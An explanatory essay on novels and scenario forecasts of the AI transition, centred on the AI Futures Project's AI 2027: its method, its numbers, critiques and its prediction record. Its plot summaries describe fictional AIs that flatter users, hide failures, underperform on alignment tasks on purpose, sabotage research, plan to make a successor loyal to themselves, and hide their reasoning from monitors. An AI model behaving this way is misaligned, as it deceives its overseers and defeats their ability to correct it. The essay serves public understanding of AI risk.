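# Stories and Scenario Forecasts of the AI Transition

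## What a story of the AI transition is

A story of the AI transition is a novel or a dated scenario about the years in which artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes people at most kinds of work. These stories are mostly about who will control the first AI this capable and what will happen to the people whose jobs it takes. Much science fiction about AI is set long after the transition. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, for example, open on a galactic society that machine minds have been running for thousands of years, so nobody in them has these worries.

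Five works give a fair idea of the range. Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) is a fast-food worker's account of software that gives the staff their orders, and of the robots that later replace them. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through three generations of runaway technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) goes through the near future month by month. It was written by a small group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. The project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* (July 2026), describes how governments might slow the transition down. Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) is a climate novel in which AI plays little part, but Robinson also had to narrate a change to the whole world that takes decades and has no single hero.

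### The terms

The *transition* is the period between the author's present and a settled world after AI has surpassed people at most work. *Manna* opens in 2010 and *Accelerando* in the 2010s. By 2026 those years have passed without the events the stories describe, but both still count because Brain and Stross were writing about their future.

The *end state* is the settled arrangement once the transition is over: who holds power, where people get their income, what they do all day, and what standing the AIs have. The arrangement is settled if people in the story can expect the next decade to work in roughly the same way as the current one, even if it is unpleasant or won't last forever. An end state is *thin* if the ending leaves most of those questions unanswered.

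A *transition narrative* is a story or dated scenario set mostly during the transition. A *scenario forecast* is a dated narrative that its authors offer as a plausible prediction, with stated assumptions and numbers. The *vantage point* is the people or institutions through whom the reader learns what happens. A *branch point* is an event at which one scenario splits into two or more continuations. *AI 2027* branches in October 2027, when a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them.

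The other terms come from AI research. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Superintelligence* is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is the *takeoff*, and writers describe it by how long it lasts. Thomas Larsen, one of the people behind *AI 2040*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread this development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of the single year the world is now heading for.

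An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff driven by AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for one in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. A takeoff can also go more slowly, at least for a while. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China hold AIs at about the level of the best human minds for years before they let an explosion begin.

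*Alignment* means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* arises because a fictional company, OpenBrain, can write down the principles it wants its AI to follow and train the AI on them, but has no reliable way to check whether the training worked.

### Some hard cases

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist at San Diego State University, published *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. Its characters have skipped forward in time inside sealed bubbles and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. The book is set some fifty million years later, and the characters argue at length about what happened to humanity. One of the better guesses is that it became something smarter and left. The transition is the novel's great mystery, but nearly all the events come after it, so the book is not a transition narrative by the definition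 above. That seems right, because nobody in it can do anything about the change and the reader never watches one step lead to the next.

A forecast that stops before AGI is harder to classify. It should count as a story of the transition if its author thinks the years it covers lead towards AGI. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, meets this test. The year-by-year scenario ends in 2026, before AGI arrives, but Kokotajlo was describing the approach to AGI and had meant to go further before he lost his nerve. The test can't rest on dates alone. Because the transition starts at the author's present, every event in the scenario falls inside it, but the same would seem to be true of any sales forecast for computer chips. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes some in which AI progress flattens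 out and leaves narrower systems for particular uses. If AI never outdoes people at most work, such a story contains no transition, however much upheaval it describes.

*Manna* is a borderline case. Brain advertises a step-by-step walk through the "robotic transition" followed by a look at the world beyond it, and he gives roughly half the text to each. In the second half, the narrator moves to a community in Australia where robots do the work, and his hosts show him round. More happens in the first half, because the tour is mostly explanation. By the end of the first half, though, the American unemployed are living in bleak public housing with no prospect of getting out, which also looks fairly settled. Brain himself presents the book as two contrasting outcomes, one hopeful and one miserable, and a reader could fairly call it a pair of end states with a transition in front. It probably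 still qualifies as a story of the transition, but only just, because most of its events come from the loss of jobs.

### Fiction, prediction and recommendation

The AI Futures Project states its goal for *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy" and adds that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The scenario often reads like a thriller. Spies steal an AI, an insider leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and frightened officials meet behind closed doors. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it engaging, and the group credits him with the fun parts. *AI 2040* has the same dated sections and much the same style, but in it the group makes recommendations.

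Novels, forecasts and recommendations about the AI transition can read alike, but they differ in what would make them wrong. Readers can fault a novel such as *Accelerando* for wooden characters or an inconsistent world, but not for failing to match later events. A forecast of 2027 is wrong if the real year turns out very different, and the AI Futures Project says that it wants people to be able to check, years later, who was right. A recommendation isn't proved wrong when nobody follows it. In *AI 2040*, Washington and Beijing sign an agreement on AI in 2029, and if they don't do so in reality, that won't show whether the agreement would have worked.

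*AI 2040* is really a mixture, and the AI Futures Project marks the join. That governments carry out the plan is the recommendation; what happens after they do is meant as prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which Alexander explains the scenario on his blog, is more specific about which actors get special treatment. America makes only good choices, by authorial decree. Everyone else has to behave believably, and that includes trying to cheat. (Alexander contributed some of the writing, so he is explaining a project he likes.)

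The difference between a prediction and a premise matters when people criticize *AI 2040*. The objection that China would never accept the deal disputes a prediction, and the AI Futures Project should answer it. If a critic says instead that no American president would propose the deal, the team can reply that this was a premise and that it never forecast it. That reply has limits, though, because a plan that no government could adopt is a bad plan, and the team's post announcing *AI 2040* claims that Plan A is "plausible enough to aim for".

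The other works contain the same kind of mixture. *AI 2027* has two endings, but only one began as the authors' best guess. They wrote the other as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. *Manna* is written as fiction, but Brain ends his description of it by asking which of its two futures society will choose, and he makes one clearly more appealing. The Centre for Future Generations gives two endings for each of its five scenarios and claims only that each ending could happen, a modest prediction that would be hard to prove wrong.

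### Vinge's wall

Vinge came to think that much of this material could not be written after trying to write it himself. His first sale to an American magazine, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in *Analog* in 1966 and was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence had been amplified by a computer link. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. In a note to a later reprint, Vinge recalled that he tried writing a story like that and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell rejected it, saying that Vinge couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else.

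On a conference panel in 1982, Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a *singularity*, thinking of something like a black hole, which lets very little information out. Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Those minds would then drive ever faster progress, including the creation of still greater minds, and at some point people's models of the world would stop applying.

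For most people this was a warning about survival, but it was also a professional problem for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology might do. Vinge suspected that these writers had felt it first. They could once set what they couldn't imagine millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations reached it within decades, and they saw what he called "an opaque wall across the future".

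In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge explained why superintelligence would be harder to understand than other big changes. He said that Mark Twain, if brought into the twenty-first century, would understand it in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. On this view, a novelist describing the world after superintelligence is in the goldfish's position.

The argument relies heavily on the goldfish comparison, perhaps too heavily. Unlike goldfish, people can ask whether their species will survive, who will own the land and whether anyone will need a job, and the answers might be intelligible even if the minds that shaped that future were not. Vinge himself looked past the wall in the same 1993 paper, where he speculated about human extinction and about human-level minds surviving as components of larger ones. He also liked to repeat the reply of a friend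 in robotics, who said that the later world would make sense to anyone whose own intelligence rose along with it, and that he planned to be one of those people. The friend's point is a fair objection to Vinge, but it doesn't much help a novelist writing for readers with ordinary human intelligence.

Writers have found ways around the difficulty of depicting superhuman minds, and Vinge listed several in Blaschke's interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003). An author can have a disaster knock civilisation back to a level that readers can follow, keep the superhuman minds offstage, or confine them somehow. In his own space operas, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, Vinge invented regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is physically impossible. Each approach leaves room for what he called "human-size characters" by keeping the superintelligence away from the story.

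A transition narrative starts in the period when ordinary extrapolation still works and moves towards the point where it fails. Vinge thought Stross's *Accelerando* was the most courageous attempt of this kind. He also remembered Stross admitting that once the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that things would be like that. The AI Futures Project faced the same problem at the branch point of *AI 2027*, where the AIs become more capable than the best humans in most fields. The team compares forecasting the AIs' strategy to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger player. It continued anyway because it thought much of the project's value lay in being concrete.

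Chess is a milder comparison than the goldfish. A spectator who can't name the grandmaster's next move can still say who will probably win, and can describe the position well until it becomes too hard to follow. A writer who accepts the chess comparison has reason to spend most of a book on the approach and to say something, though perhaps not much, about the result. The five works differ a good deal in how far they go. The table dates *Accelerando* from the 2010s through the 2070s, following Vinge's recollection, and the Kirkus review also puts the book's opening in the second decade of the century.

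| Work | Published | Years covered | Narrator | Purpose | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, *Manna* | 2003 | 2010 and the following decades | A former fast-food worker, in the first person | Fiction with a recommendation inside it | The narrator settles in an Australian community where robots do the work |
| Stross, *Accelerando* | 2005 | 2010s to at least the 2070s | Third person, following three generations of one family | Fiction, with some serious extrapolation early on | The reunited family tries to escape a transformed solar system |
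| Robinson, *The Ministry for the Future* | 2020 | 2025 to about mid-century | Many voices, around the head of a UN climate body | Fiction with policy proposals | The head of the ministry retires as carbon dioxide levels fall |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Mid-2025 to about 2030 | Unnamed chronicler, mostly inside one AI company and the White House | Prediction | Two endings: AIs wipe out humanity, or a small group keeps control of them |
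| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | 2026 to 2040, with an epilogue | Unnamed chronicler, year by year | Recommendation, with predicted effects | Governments hand final authority to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows |

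## How AI 2027 was written, step by step

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order. The team drafted the first period, up to mid-2025, asked "what would happen next", drafted the following period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again from the present. They did this many times, and they say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

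Asking what would happen next differs slightly from asking what is most likely. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. Suppose something really wild has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave it out every month, and the finished story will be too calm. Over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. So the team tried to get the main trends right and include some unlikely events. Lifland thinks they probably should have included more, though each one also gives critics something to object to.

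The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames where people play the companies and governments involved, and took comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in the technical work. (Its credits page instead lists more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants.) Before publication, the group described its exercise as exploring a world in which AGI arrives in 2027. Exercises like that can suggest how a president or a chief executive might react to AGI, but they can't test whether 2027 is the right year, because the organisers chose it beforehand.

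Five research supplements accompany the story. They cover computing power, timelines (when an AI will match the best human programmers), takeoff, the goals AIs might acquire, and security against theft.

### Who did what

Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined around the middle of the year, and the three worked on all parts of the scenario for another nine months. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the main storyline. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, worked part-time on the computing and security forecasts and the matching parts of the story. Towards the end, Larsen did a lot of the drafting while Lifland concentrated on timelines and takeoff.

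Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he said he couldn't take credit for the forecast or for most of the writing. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and was probably a very large part of the project's success. The two accounts differ slightly on how much of the prose is Alexander's. Either way, readers who find a scene convincing are responding partly to the skill of a writer who didn't make the forecast, which isn't evidence that the scene will happen.

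### Which forecasts shaped the story

Lifland told AXRP that the team made only some of its forecasts before writing the scenario. Dean's team-mates had most of the computing forecast early and put its numbers straight into the story. Those numbers were also easy to adjust later, because small changes rarely affected the plot.

The authors also forecast the AIs' goals early. They didn't know what an advanced AI would want, so they listed the possibilities and gave the AIs in the story the one they thought most likely. The list became the supplement. Under the possibility they chose, AIs come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this exact outcome only about a 10% or 20% chance.

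The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained what the team had already written, though the takeoff work did affect the spacing between milestones. Moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant reworking much of the text, so the team made few changes of that size. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the earlier date because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying.

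When Lifland began drafting the story, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the team assumed one company would stay ahead. By the time they were close to publishing, they thought a tighter race was more likely. They kept a single dominant company in the story anyway, because changing this would have affected every later section.

An explanation written afterwards can still be correct, and Lifland said that working on the timelines forecast changed his own view. Together with new data on how long a task AIs could complete, it helped move his median for broadly superhuman AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031. Still, the agreement between the supplement and the story on 2027 is weaker support for that date than it looks, because the authors chose the date before they built the model.

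### The research-speed multiplier

Much of the plot depends on a number that the AI Futures Project calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. In early 2026 it is 1.5, meaning that the fictional OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The multiplier already accounts for the time it takes to run experiments.

The multiplier in AI 2027 applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods that get more capability out of the same chips. In the scenario, better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

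AI 2027 gives a more extreme example, in which human researchers have been halving the cost of training a certain kind of model every year. If AIs take over the research and the multiplier jumps to 100, the next halving takes 365 ÷ 100 = 3.65 days. A higher multiplier doesn't change the limits on progress, so if human research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, the AIs reach the same limits in 18.25 to 36.5 days. By then the cost has halved five to ten times, to between 1/32 and 1/1,024 of what it was.

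| Date in the story | Leading AI | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems, but does badly on long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Beats the best human programmers, faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of OpenBrain's research | 10 |
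| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Dominates AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

These figures are lower than you might expect from the number of AIs. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Yet research goes only four times as fast, because programming is only one part of it. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth doing, and the experiments need chips, which are scarce. The AI Futures Project calls the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess".

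The team later found a mistake in how its timelines model used the multiplier. Lifland told AXRP that if AIs doubled the speed of research, the model made software progress twice as fast. That ignored diminishing returns. By the time an AI can double the speed of research, people and earlier AIs have made many of the easier discoveries, and the rest are harder. The mistake made AI progress too fast in the model, and Lifland gave it as one reason the team now thinks 2027 is less likely. The scenario's own explanation of the multiplier, however, does account for diminishing returns.

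The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake. For each milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next one, then divided by the multiplier. In an example Lifland gave from memory, humans would need three years to get from a superhuman programmer to an AI that is superhuman at all AI research, so with a multiplier of 5 the step takes about seven months. In the story it takes from March to August, while the multiplier climbs from 4 to 25. The team drew partly on surveys for the multipliers. The human-only times were rougher, partly because it was hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

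### From coding agents to a committee vote

The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often get it wrong. Coding agents are more useful, sometimes saving a programmer hours or days. From this, OpenBrain concludes that whichever company automates the most AI research will improve fastest, so it builds enormous data centres and trains Agent-1 to be especially good at that research.

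Agent-1's success makes it worth stealing. A trained AI is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. With Agent-1, China could speed up its own research by nearly 50%. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and in mid-2026 its leader begins merging the country's best AI researchers into one group led by a company, DeepCent. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal an OpenBrain model only once. The leadership decides to wait for a better model than Agent-1, at the risk that OpenBrain will tighten its security first.

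In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers and installing copies of itself. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only 200 employees, 50 officials and the Chinese spies among them know everything it can do, and only ten of the employees work on alignment.

In February the President considers nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security rules. These come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's login to help them copy Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a heavily protected site. DeepCent, which was about six months behind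 in mid-2026, is two months behind by August 2027, and OpenBrain's executives can use the narrower gap to argue against slowing down.

Two technical advances in March produce Agent-3. The first lets a model reason without writing its thoughts in words. When a model reasons in text, it can pass itself only about 17 bits of information with each *token*, a word or part of a word. The new method, which AI 2027 calls *neuralese*, feeds thousands of internal numbers back into the model and may carry more than 1,000 times as much information. The second is *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which OpenBrain uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to produce those answers quickly, and repeats the process.

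With neuralese, researchers also can no longer learn what an AI is thinking by reading its notes. The AI Futures Project said that, to its knowledge, no leading company had used neuralese in its best models when the scenario came out. It wrote that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

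Agent-3 is dishonest in small ways, flattering its users and covering up failures. Its lies become rarer with training, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 goes through much more of this training, supervised by the less capable Agent-3. By September, Agent-4 has its own goals. It is sabotaging research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

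Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. As Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, the big companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. An AI that stays and keeps its makers' trust can eventually influence both the company and the government.

The alignment part of the plot is supported by less analysis than the computing part. The team had no numerical model of whether alignment would succeed. Lifland said that the authors worked out the AIs' motives at a whiteboard, and that the story's AIs ended up misaligned probably because most of the team already expected misalignment.

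OpenBrain then notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to Agent-4's workings, which suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Either sign could have an innocent explanation, but together they are enough for the alignment researchers to write a memo.

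This step is bigger than it looks, because the AI Futures Project thinks it "very plausible" that a real company wouldn't catch an AI doing this. If OpenBrain had missed the signs, its safety team would not have written the memo, and there would have been nothing to leak.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is close behind, and in October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose America its lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and better monitoring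 while work continues at almost full speed. The story branches here, and in one continuation the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

### Decisions that could have gone differently

*AI 2027* has to explain who let machines run everything, which a novel set long after the transition can leave out, so it includes people who had a choice. The President could have imposed strict security before the theft. Chinese leaders could have settled for Agent-1. The Americans could have taken the offer seriously when China approached their diplomats in August 2027 about an arms control treaty for AI.

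Because the steps depend on each other, a reader can change one and see what else changes. If OpenBrain had prevented the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent might still have been several months further behind in October. The safety team's request would then have been much easier to grant, even with the same evidence against Agent-4.

The executives' argument is open to question even after the theft. In August, DeepCent is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10, against OpenBrain's 25. On those figures, OpenBrain could probably stop for about two months before DeepCent caught up, and perhaps for longer. That is enough time to run more tests, though not much time to solve alignment. But executives would understandably hate to give up two months when, at Agent-4's multiplier of 50, they are worth about eight years of ordinary research on algorithms, at least until diminishing returns set in.

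Some steps in the story depend on how the technology turns out rather than on anyone's decision, such as whether neuralese works or whether training gives an AI the wrong goals. Readers who doubt one of these steps can say which one, and the AI Futures Project invited them to write their own version from the point where they think the story first goes wrong. Steven Veld, a researcher the group mentored, wrote a scenario with several competing AIs. Lifland told AXRP that China takes an American AI in this scenario, as it does in AI 2027, but that the AI arranges the theft itself.

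## What concrete detail does to probability and to checking

The long chain of steps that makes *AI 2027* easy to argue with also makes it less likely to come true as written. China can't be more likely to steal an AI in February 2027 than to steal one at some point, because a theft in February is only one way that could happen. The probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability of A alone.

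A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a story has twelve steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so a reader who finds every step convincing should still think the whole story very unlikely. Even at 95% per step, the chance is only 54%.

The objection to detailed scenarios depends on a psychological claim as well as this arithmetic. The claim is that the same details make a story *feel* more likely, because people judge an event partly by how easily they can picture it and how well its parts fit together. If that is right, readers will finish a good scenario more confident than when they started, although they should be less confident in it than in a one-line summary.

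### Linda, Poland and Jimmy Carter

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence in 1983. They told 142 students about a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Then they asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

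Some critics think the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem and is closer to scenario writing. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts for probabilities, and each analyst saw only one version of the question. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension.

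The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, much as the theft of Agent-2 gives OpenBrain's executives a reason not to slow down. But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The second group may have overestimated because the story was neat, or the first group may have forgotten about Poland, in which case its answer should have been at least 0.47%. If the first group did forget, the extra detail helped by pointing out a route to the event. Scenario writers often say that this is the purpose of scenarios.

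John Carroll's 1978 study is harder to explain away. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine watching Jimmy Carter win and others to imagine watching Gerald Ford win. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. He found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season. Imagining a victory provides no new information about who will win, so it shouldn't have changed their expectations. None of the participants in either study read a long forecast with footnotes, so the size of the effect on readers of *AI 2027* is unknown.

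### Why a writer might include unlikely events anyway

The AI Futures Project doesn't dispute that added detail makes a story less probable. In the post that launched the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". On AXRP, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are more useful to think about. The host, Daniel Filan, added that whatever happens will contain many unlikely details. This seems right, since an accurate history of the last five years would have looked very improbable five years ago. On this view, a scenario is a sample from the possible futures, and the low probability of the exact story is no reason to prefer another equally detailed story.

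The twelve-step calculation also assumes that the conclusion needs all twelve steps, but some steps have substitutes. In *AI 2027*, researchers lose the ability to read an AI's reasoning because the AI starts to think in neuralese. The AI Futures Project notes that models might instead learn an artificial language that people can't follow, or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. If, for illustration, each of these three routes independently had a 40% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%. A critic who multiplied by 40% for neuralese alone would make the outcome look about half as likely as it is.

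Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also mislead when people forget to update the later ones to reflect the earlier outcomes. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, and got about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method looks doubtful because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than first thought and should get better odds for the fifth.

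Lifland's point that a story made only of likely months is too calm gets stronger as the story gets longer. At his rate of 3% a month, the chance of getting through 60 months without anything extraordinary is 0.97^60, or about 16%. The completely calm story is still the best single guess, about 32 times as likely as any particular story with one extraordinary event in a named month. But there are so many eventful stories that the chance of one of them happening is 84%. A writer who wants to show what five years might be like should include at least one strange event, even though both the event and its month will probably be wrong.

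People who grade forecasts have a version of the same problem. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions in its 2018 to 2025 editions. It points out that a forecaster could score well and still "say nothing" by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

I think these replies rebut the claim that detailed scenarios are worthless, but they are less help to a reader who wants to know how much to believe. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario follows the team's most likely view on timelines, misalignment and government involvement. But the plot events have no probabilities attached, so readers often have to guess whether a given event is a central forecast or just a detail.

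### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title of *AI 2027* also causes confusion. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains two numbers that people often mix up. The *modal year* is the year in which a forecaster thinks an event is most likely to happen. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of happening.

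Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. Their modal year is 2027, but their median is 2029, because the running total is 41% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029. They can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 75% chance that AGI comes later.

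*AI 2027* was in roughly this position. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, but they exaggerated the change by comparing his old modal year with newer medians. The medians had still moved a lot in the nine months after publication. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

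The newspapers had some excuse, because the scenario has a year in its title, its introduction calls it a "best guess", and the note came seven months late. But Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and in it he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". One of the scenario's authors gave the same figure for his own view when replying to a sceptic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which means he had thought there was about a one in five chance that events would go even faster.

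### The dispute over the timelines model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist and blogger titotal (2025), examines the model that the AI 2027 team published to support its date for a superhuman programmer. One of the model's two methods uses AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. The AI 2027 team gave about 40% of the weight to a curve that grows faster than exponentially.

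The faster curve starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes, which takes 4.5 months to double. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite.

That deadline doesn't depend on how capable AIs are at the start. As titotal pointed out, you could start with a time horizon of one nanosecond and require a trillion years for a superhuman programmer, and the curve would still reach that requirement before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, one of its most important numbers.

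titotal accepted that a curve with an absurd end can still be a decent approximation for a few years, but asked whether anything supported this one. The team argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this would hold for AIs, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of very long projects. The team had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against the curve, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

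Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and admitted that a graph they had promoted didn't show a typical run of the model, but they kept their main conclusion. Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman programmer but still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. He and Kokotajlo argued that even someone who rejected the faster curve should put the chance above 10%. In July 2025 the team announced further updates that moved the median a year and a half later.

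Other people who looked at the dispute took positions between the two sides. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees with the criticism of the curve, and its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code, but it defends using imperfect models. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* criticizes titotal for sometimes demanding too close a match with past data.

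titotal has the stronger argument about the curve. If a method gives nearly the same date for very different starting points, its forecast depends little on how good today's AIs are. This weakens the case for 2027 but doesn't affect the plot. It does more damage to the impression of rigour. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with "seemingly-rigorous research". Simulations and graphs may affect readers in much the same way as vivid details do.

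### How the 2021 scenario did

There has been more time to check the predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting that models would reason step by step in text, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that America would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. He made these predictions more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

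On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed mistakes. Kokotajlo had expected the export controls in mid-2024 and AI's first win against people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came earlier, in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted hadn't appeared. Alexander thought that someone who didn't check the date could mistake Kokotajlo's post for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years.

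This record is impressive, but Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he assessed it, so his assessment wasn't independent. And people remember the post because it did well. Many other people made predictions about AI in 2021, and a fair test of scenario writing would have to include the forgotten ones.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded itself again in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, the team estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule but admitted that some were easy.

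The 65% depends on how you average. The team first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team thinks is less informative than what AIs can do, so averaging by category was reasonable.

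| What *AI 2027* predicted | What the team found |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
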